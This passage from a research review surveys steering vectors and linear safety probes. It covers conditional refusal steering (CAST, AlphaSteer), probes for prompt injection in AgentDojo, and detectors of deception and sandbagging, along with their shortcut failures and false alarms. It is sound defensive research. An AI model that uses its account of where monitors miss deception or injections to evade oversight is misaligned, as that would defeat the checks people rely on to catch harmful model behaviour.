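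A language model named the main concept that steering added to each response, and consistency was the average similarity between these names. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the separate directions were more consistent than the difference in means. Some of this advantage came from the selection step, because randomly chosen paired differences that passed the same filter were also more consistent than the difference in means in five of seven cases. None of these comparisons isolates the nearest-neighbor step, so it is unclear whether nearest-neighbor pairing works better than random pairing.

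### When matching removes too much

Matching can also remove too much, since the features that two matched texts share may help produce the behavior. Suppose a model adds safety warnings when it recognizes a medical question. Comparing medical answers that have warnings with medical answers that lack them leaves the recognition of medicine out of the resulting vector. If later layers need that signal as well as the one for warnings, the vector may not produce warnings in a conversation about cooking. Similarly, in Kuli's speech experiment, removing everything that the emotions shared stopped the "angry" vector from producing anger.

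Some concepts consist largely of features that a researcher might want to match across the two sets. Formal writing, for example, has longer words, fewer contractions and more complete sentences. Pairs matched on all of these features would be well controlled, but they would differ little in formality.

Matching can also leave a difference that is too small to estimate. Suppose it reduces the wanted difference to a fraction g of its former length and gives the pairs a correlation of c. The error is then multiplied by √(1 − c), so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only if g is greater than √(1 − c). This requires keeping at least 32% of the wanted difference when c = 0.9, and at least 71% when c = 0.5. Scaling up a short vector doesn't help, because the error grows by the same factor. Losing some signal may be more acceptable for a detector, which is meant to tell similar inputs apart, than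 for steering.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that topic-matched harmless prompts gave a direction with no practical effect on refusal in one small model. This shows that matching can fail, but not how often, and Petrov leaves open whether the result would hold for other model designs, model sizes or sets of prompts.

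In the planted-topic test, however, steering towards the ten concepts did not need the topic. Deleting the topic direction gave a score of 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 that the plain displacement reached with balanced data. Steering towards a behavior that a model shows only on certain subjects may still need the topic.

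## Steering on inputs unlike the training data

Researchers compute a steering vector from one set of prompts and then apply it to others, which may carry different instructions, concern another subject or be unrelated to the behavior being steered. Steering can fail on any of these, but it also fails surprisingly often on new prompts from the same dataset, so a failure in a new domain isn't always caused by the change of domain.

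### Variation within one dataset

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test, covering 40 datasets of two-option questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector as the difference in means at the answer token, with the answer letters balanced, and added multiples of it from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured how far the logit of the desired answer (the raw score that determines its probability) exceeded that of the other answer. They then fitted a line to this gap against the multiple and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the desired answer less likely.

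On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the training pairs had been balanced so that each was the desired answer equally often.

One vector can push the answers to similar questions in opposite directions. If the later layers were linear, adding the vector would change the logit of A minus the logit of B by the same amount for every question. This would help the desired answer when it is A and hurt it equally when it is B, so the average effect would be zero on a test where A and B are the desired answer equally often. A vector can therefore work on such a test only if the later layers combine it with the prompt's information about each option, and the result may differ from one prompt to the next.

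### Predicting which vectors work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. They fitted each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

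Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. The first is agreement, the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean vector. The second is separation, the gap between the classes along the vector relative to the spread within each class. On datasets with higher agreement and separation, steering had larger average effects and shifted the model in the wrong direction on fewer questions. The two properties correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

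Braun concludes in his thesis that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviors that the model represents nonlinearly. Low agreement fits this explanation, but it would also appear if a dataset mixed several behaviors under one label, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raise. Sampling error is a less likely cause. When Braun and colleagues repeatedly drew 200 to 500 training questions, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other, so adding more questions of the same kind would hardly have changed them.

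They also built vectors from the same questions with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. A low cosine between vectors from two settings is therefore weak evidence that a vector from one setting will fail in the other. The vectors may share a modest component that produces most of the steering effect, as the answer-letter component did in Gao and colleagues' tests.

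I would not treat the finding in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) as a real conflict with the result on separation, though it appears to contradict it. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-text answers. Separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the average score. But they measured separation as the raw difference between positive and negative examples, which the paper describes once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores. Neither version divides by the spread, so a large value doesn't mean that the classes are well separated. They also compared separation with the score after steering, not with the change that steering produced, so a trait the model already shows would count as a success.

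The same study varied the number of contrast examples. The published curves are for one persona, a vegan. With few examples, the trait score peaked at a low steering strength, while with more examples it kept rising at higher strengths. The raw difference between the classes shrank as the number of examples grew.

Sampling error could explain both observations. Suppose the true difference has length 3 and a small sample adds a random error of length 6. The estimated vector then has length 6.7 and a cosine of 0.45 with the true difference. With 16 times as many examples, the error has length 1.5, the estimated vector has length 3.4, and the cosine is 0.89. Adding twice the small-sample vector moves an activation 13.4 units in total and 6 units along the true difference. Adding four times the large-sample vector moves it the same total distance, but 12 units along the true difference.

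### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by fitting a vector in one setting and using it in another. They changed the setting by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steerability in the original and changed settings had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before the change, though the effect was weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

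Some settings make a model hard to steer with any vector, so the researchers divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector fitted in the new setting. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, but the correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). If the pattern holds, it is inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

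These tests changed the instructions but kept the questions within the same dataset, so they provide little evidence about the effect of applying a vector computed from chat transcripts to legal documents or code.

### Sentiment vectors from different corpora

*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) covers much larger changes of domain, although it scores the sentiment of text and doesn't steer. The study used three collections with human ratings: Facebook posts, a mixture of genres such as news and travel guides, and literary texts that include Danish hymns from as early as 1798. For each collection, the researchers computed the difference between the mean embeddings of clearly positive and clearly negative sentences. The embeddings came from a small multilingual model trained to judge sentence similarity.

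They then scored every collection with every vector. The scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.66 to 0.70 when the vector came from the same collection and 0.64 to 0.67 when it came from another, so the direction transferred with almost no loss. Language models may behave differently, because this model was trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

However, a rank correlation cannot detect a uniform shift in the scores. If every hymn scored ten points higher than it should, the hymns would keep the same order and the correlation would not change. The result supports using one direction to rank sentences within a corpus, but not using the same zero point or threshold for hymns and Facebook posts.

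Neutral sentences lay to one side of the line between the positive and negative averages, giving the whole cloud of sentences a banana shape. For example, suppose the negative average is (−1, 0), the positive average is (1, 0) and the neutral average is (0, 0.5). Adding half of the positive–negative difference to a neutral sentence gives (1, 0.5), which has the right sentiment but keeps the 0.5 in the second coordinate. A vector fitted on positive and neutral sentences would be (1, −0.5), which removes it. Whether that is desirable depends on what the second coordinate represents. If neutral sentences are mostly factual descriptions, this vector would make the text more positive but also less factual.

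### A changed direction or a shifted starting point

A steering vector can fail in a new domain because the behavior has a different direction there. It can also fail when the direction is the same, because the activations are in a different region before steering.

In the earlier example, activations along the direction averaged 40 without the behavior and 44 with it. Suppose the averages in a new domain are 50 and 54. Adding 4 still moves an average activation from one class to the other, so ordinary steering may work well. But the affine edit, which sets the coordinate to 44, would put it 6 below the new domain's average without the behavior. A rule that steers whenever the coordinate exceeds 42 would steer on almost every input. Subtracting the new domain's average before applying the rule would fix the problem.

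If the behavior's direction on new inputs is 60 degrees from the one found on the training data, adding 4 units along the old direction moves the activation only 2 units along the new one and about 3.5 units perpendicular to it. Recentering doesn't correct this.

Researchers can distinguish a changed direction from a shifted starting point by fitting a second vector on labeled examples from the new domain. If the new vector steers well and the old one does not, the direction has probably changed. A shifted starting point is easier to find, because researchers only need to compare average activations on unlabeled text from each domain, provided the behavior is about as common in both. Both problems can occur together. Tan and colleagues report similar patterns for the cosine between vectors and for unsteered behavior, so the weaker transfer they found could come from either problem.

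Even a steering vector that transfers perfectly to new inputs does harm if it makes the model refuse a harmless request. Several methods therefore use reference data to decide when to steer, or how strongly. Most of these methods depend on the absolute position of the activations, so they are more sensitive than plain vector addition to shifts in the activations before steering.

### A condition vector and a threshold

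Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method known as CAST. It has one vector for the behavior, refusal, and a second vector c for the condition, such as a harmful request. For an activation h, it computes the cosine between h and the projection of h onto c, which equals

s(h) = |h·c| / (|h| |c|)

It adds the refusal vector only if s(h) falls on the chosen side of a threshold. (In practice the method also passes the projection through a tanh function, which compresses large values.)

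To find c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with random instructions from Alpaca, the general collection of instructions. They centered all the activations and took the first principal component. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separated the two sets, so Alpaca defines what counts as normal.

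"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" tests a method that steers a model toward refusal only when a condition flags the prompt as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the method raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, and only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 new Alpaca instructions. This is good evidence that the condition works on Alpaca, but because the training and test instructions both came from that source, the result doesn't show how the condition handles harmless requests that look different.

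In that model, the method triggered a refusal when s(h) was *below* 0.048, so any activation with little or no component along c triggers one, whether or not it resembles a harmful prompt. The researchers centered the data when they computed c, but the formula uses h without centering it, so a new format that changes the shared offset could push every prompt across the threshold.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing method, report a failure of this sort. They tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and all three models scored 0% on both sets, compared with between 44% and 96% without steering. According to their analysis, CAST had classified the problems as malicious. Yet Llama 3.1 8B with CAST still answered 90.0% of a set of safe questions designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, close to the 92.4% it answered without steering. The mathematics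 problems may have been further than these questions from the data on which they fitted CAST's condition.

A score of exactly zero depends as much on the setup as on the method. In two later comparisons by other groups, CAST lowered scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by at most 3.4 percentage points in any model.

The same rule is useful when an operator wants a model to refuse everything unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues reversed the comparison so that a model would, for instance, answer only health questions and refuse the rest. This also worked on categories absent from the training data, and it worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others.

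### An edit that vanishes on benign prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a constraint. It adds λΔh to the activation h, where Δ is a matrix and Δh should be zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

Sheng and colleagues build Δ in two stages. They first collect the last-token activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H and compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. Benign activations have almost no component along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, so an edit that depends only on those directions leaves benign prompts nearly unchanged. Few eigenvalues are exactly zero in a large sample, so the researchers treat a chosen percentage of the smallest ones as zero. They then fit Δ by regularized regression, using only the corresponding directions, so that Δh approximates r on malicious prompts.

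The regression has the same target r for every malicious prompt, so its solution simplifies to

h′ = h + λ(g·h) r

for some fixed vector g. AlphaSteer is therefore an ordinary refusal vector whose strength comes from a linear probe. The probe's score is close to 1 on the malicious training prompts and close to 0 on the benign ones.

The constraint does not guarantee that the score g·h will be near zero for a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the benign sample. The score will be near zero if the prompt's activation varies only along directions found in that sample. If the activation also has a component along the permitted directions, the score could be large enough to cause a refusal. It could also be negative, in which case the edit subtracts the refusal vector.

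AlphaSteer raised the share of attacks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 48% to 92%, averaged across seven types of jailbreak. The average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness, including the two sets of mathematics problems, was 67.3 with the edit and 67.1 without it. In the other two models, this average fell by less than two points. How far this result generalizes depends on how closely the benign sample resembles those tests.

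### Harmless prompts close to harmful ones

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They started from 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, a language model wrote five harmless prompts with the same structure and five that used the same alarming words innocently. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model answered and the change in its MMLU score in percentage points.

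| Model | Answered, unsteered | Answered, AlphaSteer | Answered, CAST | MMLU change, AlphaSteer | MMLU change, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 94.2 | 82.4 | −4.88 | −3.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2 | 95.8 | 91.4 | −10.29 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1 | 73.8 | 70.8 | −2.50 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8 | 94.8 | 76.8 | −10.20 | −0.52 |

CAST made Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts it would otherwise have answered, while its MMLU score barely moved. With AlphaSteer, Mistral and Gemma still answered almost all the nearby harmless prompts but lost ten points on MMLU, so using either test alone would have missed the damage from one of the methods.

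The conditions on when to steer still help a great deal. When Canesse and colleagues added a refusal vector for every prompt, the models answered only 28% to 67% of the harmless ones.

The harmless prompts that were wrongly refused also resembled harmful requests in different ways, depending on the method and model. In Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and rarely refused those that shared its words. CAST wrongly refused more prompts with shared words in Gemma, and more with shared structure in Llama. This looks like the same problem as a confound in a contrast set, and adding such prompts to the benign data would be a natural remedy. A researcher would need to test the result on other harmful topics, because the improvement might be limited to prompts like those added.

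### Strength set by distance

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses a steering strength for each activation based on how far it can move before it leaves the region where the target behavior normally occurs. The reference data are prompts on which the model already shows that behavior. In CAST and AlphaSteer, by contrast, "normal" refers to harmless requests.

They reduce the activations to the principal components that hold 40% of the variance and whiten them with the covariance of the reference prompts. Distance from the reference average in this space is called the Mahalanobis distance. The allowed region contains everything within a radius ε that covers 95% of the reference prompts. If z is the activation's position relative to the center and m is the steering vector, both in whitened units, the method picks the largest α for which

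|z + αm| ≤ ε

This is a quadratic equation in α. If no value satisfies it, the method uses the α that brings the activation closest to the center.

For example, let ε = 2 and m = (1, 0). An ordinary prompt at (−4, 0) gets α = 6, which moves it to the far edge of the region at (2, 0). A harmless prompt from an unfamiliar domain might lie at (−10, 5). No multiple of m brings it inside the region, so the method sets α = 10 and moves it to (0, 5). The unfamiliar prompt is moved farther than the ordinary one and still ends up outside the region. The method limits overshooting but has no rule for leaving irrelevant prompts unchanged.

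Vogels and colleagues tested six models on seven datasets by measuring how many undesired answers steering corrected. Their method had the best average rank, 1.67, against 1.93 for an earlier adaptive method called MERA. In open-ended writing, it also avoided the nonsense that MERA sometimes caused. The comparison with fixed-strength steering is less convincing, because they tried only two strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, their method's average strength over layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for the weaker fixed version, so some of its advantage may come from steering more strongly. In the main experiments, they did not measure how steering affects responses to unrelated harmless prompts.

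### A separate control set

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by using separate data for the target and for what steering should leave alone. The source is 32 toxic sentences, the target is 32 non-toxic ones, and the control set is another 32 non-toxic ones. At each layer, a logistic classifier learns to distinguish the source from the control set. Its output, between 0 and 1, scales the steering for every token.

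The distinction matters most when the target is narrow. If the target is a set of refusals, ordinary requests don't resemble it, so a method that leaves only target-like text unsteered would steer them all. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. The control set contained sentences with the same structure as the banana sentences but about other subjects, such as the scientific name of the domestic cat.

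The toxicity tests compared methods at strengths that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU scores by at most 3%. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means, fixed strength | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference in means, scaled by classifier | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
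| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The control set included neither Wikipedia nor MMLU, so the result is some evidence that 32 sentences can protect a wider range of harmless text. The comparison may be unfair to AlphaSteer. If AlphaSteer also had only 32 benign sentences, they would have constrained at most 32 of more than a thousand directions.

A logistic classifier's output approaches 0 or 1 as an activation moves away from the boundary, even in regions with no training data. An unfamiliar prompt could therefore receive almost no steering or almost the full amount. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues checked that the classifier's confidence was accurate on new toxicity data, but that check doesn't cover other kinds of text.

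A direct test would be to fit the method on benign data that leaves out a whole domain, such as mathematics, and measure how often the model refuses prompts from that domain, then add the domain and repeat. If the refusals disappear, the missing data caused them. If they remain, the refusal condition probably depends on something that mathematics problems and harmful requests share.

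## Safety probes: which negative examples to train and test on

A safety probe can learn any feature that separates the positive training examples from the negative ones. If every deceptive example is long and every honest one is short, a probe that measures length will score as well on these examples as one that measures deception.

Researchers normally test a probe on examples they left out of training. This shows whether the probe has memorized its training examples, but it cannot reveal a flaw that the training and test examples share. If the deceptive examples in both sets are longer than the rest, a probe that detects length instead of deception will still score well.

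For example, suppose each activation of an AI agent has two entries: how far the conversation has gone, and whether the agent has just read malicious text. All positives are at (4, 1) and all negatives are at (0, 0). A probe that uses the difference in means, (4, 1), scores the positives 17 and the negatives 0. A threshold halfway between these scores separates the two groups perfectly, including on held-out examples of the same kinds. But a harmless moment late in the conversation, at (4, 0), scores 16, so the probe wrongly flags it.

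Adding late harmless moments to the negatives helps a trained classifier more than it helps a difference in means. If half the negatives are late harmless moments at (4, 0), the average negative is (2, 0) and the difference in means is (2, 1). A late harmless moment then still scores 8, close to an attack's 9. A trained classifier can put all its weight on the second entry, the only one that separates the two.

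### Probes for prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not request. An operator can screen everything the agent reads with a probe that takes little compute, and send only suspicious items to a slower check, such as another language model. Each false alarm then adds one run of the slower check.

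In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a flaw of this kind in the standard test for these probes. They ran six open models, about 23,000 times each, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking service. The probes read the model's activation just before each agent action. In the standard setup, the positives are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are all other moments in the same attacked runs. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

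To measure how much this matters, they fitted a classifier that used no activations, only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 on new tasks in the applications it was trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new applications. The standard probes reached 0.97–1.00. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

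They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also built "look-alikes", which keep an injection's formatting but contain a harmless notice. At the default probability threshold of 0.5, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

To fix this, they added clean twins, look-alikes and all the other moments of attack-free runs to the negatives. They also added attacks without the special formatting to the positives, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. Because they changed the classifier too, they trained the new one on the standard data for comparison. The table gives medians over the six models. "Harmless instructions" are requests to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, and none of the probes were trained on them.

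| Measure | Standard probe, seen apps | New classifier, seen apps | New classifier and negatives, seen apps | Standard probe, new apps | New classifier, new apps | New classifier and negatives, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
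| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 89% | 58% |

In the applications seen during training, the new classifier accounts for almost half of the gain in AUROC and a third of the drop in false alarms on clean twins. The drop in false alarms on look-alikes comes almost entirely from the data.

Adding each kind of matched negative mainly reduced false positives on that kind. The starting probe flagged 57% of clean twins and 96% of look-alikes. Adding only twins to the training data lowered these rates to 22% and 89%, and adding only look-alikes lowered them to 37% and 12%. Replacing the added twins with the same number of attack-free moments from other points in the conversation still left 45% of the twins flagged, so more harmless data alone was not enough. The fix for formatting carried over only partly to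 other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two other formats that the training data contained only as attacks, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them.

### The cost in new applications

In new applications, the share of plain-text attacks flagged at the default threshold fell from 95% to 58%. But the improved probe ranked these attacks above their clean twins more often than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so many attacks that scored above their twins were still below the 0.5 threshold.

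The lower scores probably also explain much of the drop in false alarms there. For formatted attacks, the AUROC against clean twins rose only from 0.90 to 0.92, which is too little to cut false alarms from 70% to 6% without also missing attacks. The new negatives seem to have worked partly by making the probe flag fewer inputs overall, as a higher threshold would have done.

Kale and Vishwanath compared the probes more fairly by setting each probe's threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs (the text an agent gets back from its tools). They then counted how many attacks each probe caught, including only attacks that had fooled the agent.

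| Where used, and source of the threshold | Standard probe | New classifier | New classifier and negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen apps, traffic from training apps | 79% | 91% | 95% |
| New apps, traffic from training apps | 80% | 69% | 82% |
| New apps, their own traffic | 87% | 82% | 74% |

The standard probe does better in the last row. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold high enough to pass 99% of normal outputs is also above the scores of most clean twins, so it hides most of the shortcut. Matched negatives are most useful when harmless traffic often resembles an attack. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe flagged 22% of look-alikes in seen applications, and the improved probe flagged 2%.

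The same data also improved a simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In seen applications, the share of look-alikes it flagged fell from 81% to 4%, and it distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. But in new applications, with the threshold from the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe. This difference in threshold transfer is one of the better arguments for reading activations here.

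All of these results come from one benchmark, which reuses the attackers' account details within each application. The probes may therefore have partly learned to recognize those details in applications seen in training. The new applications share none of these details, and AUROC improved much less on them.

### Instruction pairs for deception probes

Deception is harder to label than injected text, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by labeling each example by its instruction. Both examples in a training pair use the same factual statement as the model's response, but one system prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person", according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and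 colleagues, 2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave out the end of the statement so that the probe cannot use whether the statement is true.

As with other pairs of opposite instructions, the wording of the prompts does not cancel. The label is also "told to deceive", which is not the same as "lied". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

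agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive, the instruction labels and the lie labels agree on 80% of examples. If it always obeys, the labels agree on every example, and no test on that data can distinguish a probe for lies from a probe for instructions. The paper also inserted replies that stated no value, so none could be a lie. The probes still separated the two instructions.

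Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 in tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But it also flagged honest responses in conversations about deception. We would expect this, because only the positive examples in its training data have a prompt that mentions deception. Honest answers in conversations about deception would be the obvious matched negatives.

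Natarajan and colleagues found similar errors with the same instruction pair in Gemma 2 9B. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under a prompt that encouraged leaving out damaging information. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

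They then trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because we would expect the same pattern even from a probe that tracked wording. The two members of each pair contain the same fact and differ only in their instructions, so changing the facts should affect the difference between them much less than changing the instructions does. The percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied, and they tested only three layers of Gemma.

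### Matching the pair to the kind of deception

A better instruction pair could still improve detection. Across ten test datasets, the original pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 in Gemma. The pair that did best on a separate validation set raised this by 0.032, and choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it by 0.108. On one dataset, in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. (A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank honest answers above lies.)

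The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each pair. They also generated a dataset for each of 16 types of deception and used it to test the probe designed for that type. The matching probe beat the original on 12 of the 16 datasets but ranked among the best three on only eight, so knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably.

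More varied instructions also didn't help on average in a larger comparison. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested probes on 31 open-weight models whose system prompts led them to lie about trivia. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Replacing the original training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs lowered the median score from 0.84 to 0.81. The score rose from 0.85 to 0.91 in DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B.

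Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide a behavior. For example, some acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked. The well-matched negatives were questions in the same format about things the model had no reason to hide, such as whether it knew the user's age. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on this test. When the researchers produced the gender behavior with a system prompt instead of training, AUROC was still only 0.68, so the training was not the main obstacle to detecting this kind of lie.

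### Text the model did not write

Instruction pairs are off-policy training data, meaning that the monitored model did not write the responses. One advantage is that both members of a pair can contain exactly the same words. But the model is reading a statement inserted into its own turn, which may differ from deciding to lie. Researchers at Anthropic describe the hypothesis that lie detectors generalize poorly because they learn the wrong features when trained on off-policy lies. Kirch and colleagues examine this question in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026).

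Off-policy text also introduces a confound if different authors wrote the positives and the negatives. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) tested sandbagging detectors that classify embeddings of a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the positives and negatives came from the same model. They also separated two models' honest answers, so they had learned to detect which model wrote the text. A researcher can easily check any detector for this confound by testing whether it separates honest text from the two authors.

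Having the same model write both the positive and negative examples isn't always enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes on transcripts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model prompted either to sandbag or to answer normally. The paper notes that this model was weaker than some of the models to be monitored, so even its normal answers might look like underperformance. The negative examples would then contain some of what the probe is supposed to detect. In the same study, general deception probes gave higher scores to one model trained to sandbag but failed on another.

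Probes can still work on off-policy text. The probes in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, and the falsification probe reached the AUROC of 0.979 reported earlier. However, GLM's activations can only reflect what GLM infers from the transcript, not Gemini's private intentions. That may be enough to detect falsified reports, which leave evidence in the transcript, but not a lie that only the speaker could recognize.

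On-policy data also has a problem, because honest answers and lies contain different words. For a new probe, Cooney and colleagues reduced this difference by asking the model "did you lie?" after each answer. They instructed the model to lie and then confess in some training prompts, and to lie and then deny it in others. The model answers "no" both when it has been honest and when it is denying a lie, so the answer alone does not determine the label.

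Examples of spontaneous lying are also rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and honesty with one to ten positives. On average, training with many negatives worked better than using equal numbers of both. Part of the reason is simple for a difference in means. If both classes have variance s² along some direction, the error has variance

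s²/n₊ + s²/n₋

This is 0.4s² with five examples of each, and about 0.2s² with five positives and thousands of negatives. Adding more negatives barely reduces it further, because the remaining error comes from the positives. More negatives may still improve a trained probe's estimate of how activations vary, which affects the discriminant direction. But extra negatives can do harm if they come from a different source than the positives, because the source then becomes a confound.

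### Projecting onto persona components

When good negative examples are unavailable, researchers can instead limit which directions a probe may use. They hope that a few directions in the activations carry a general signal for deception, and that removing the others will also remove the confounds.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for these directions using a separate set of reference data. They had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and answer the same ten questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character, subtracted the mean over all characters, and computed the principal components. They then projected the activations from ordinary deception datasets onto the first three components and trained probes on the resulting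 three numbers. They did the same with flattering and critical characters to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

On ten datasets, five for each behavior, the projection improved most probes that were trained on one dataset and tested on another. It made some probes worse when the training and test data came from the same dataset, which is natural because features specific to a dataset are useful within it. An axis that combined both sets of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

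The improvement across datasets is encouraging, but some of the individual comparisons are very noisy. The smallest test set had 22 examples, so an AUROC of 0.75 on it has a standard error of about 0.1. The study also covers only two small Llama models. The choice of characters is also a choice of reference data. The deceptive characters mostly leave out damaging facts, so the resulting components may work better for concealment than for outright lies.

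### Selecting a subspace

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, took the components from the training data itself. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. A probe that used all directions had an AUROC of 0.706 when the model had to report whether it had used insider information, 0.874 when it had to confirm that it had not, and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset.

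A search over the first 100 principal components of the training activations selected the subset that transferred best to each target dataset. A probe trained only on role-play then reached 0.929 on the report dataset with 13 components and 0.832 on sandbagging with 14. Probes trained directly on the target data did only slightly better. The search used labels from the target datasets, so these scores are upper bounds, but they show that the role-play data contained most of the needed signal and that the original probe had put its weight on the wrong components.

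To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described the contrast between them and rated how likely it was to help detect deception elsewhere. Nineteen components received the maximum observed rating twice. One of them separated denying or deflecting from giving specific details. A low-rated component mostly separated talk of medical leave from talk of project status.

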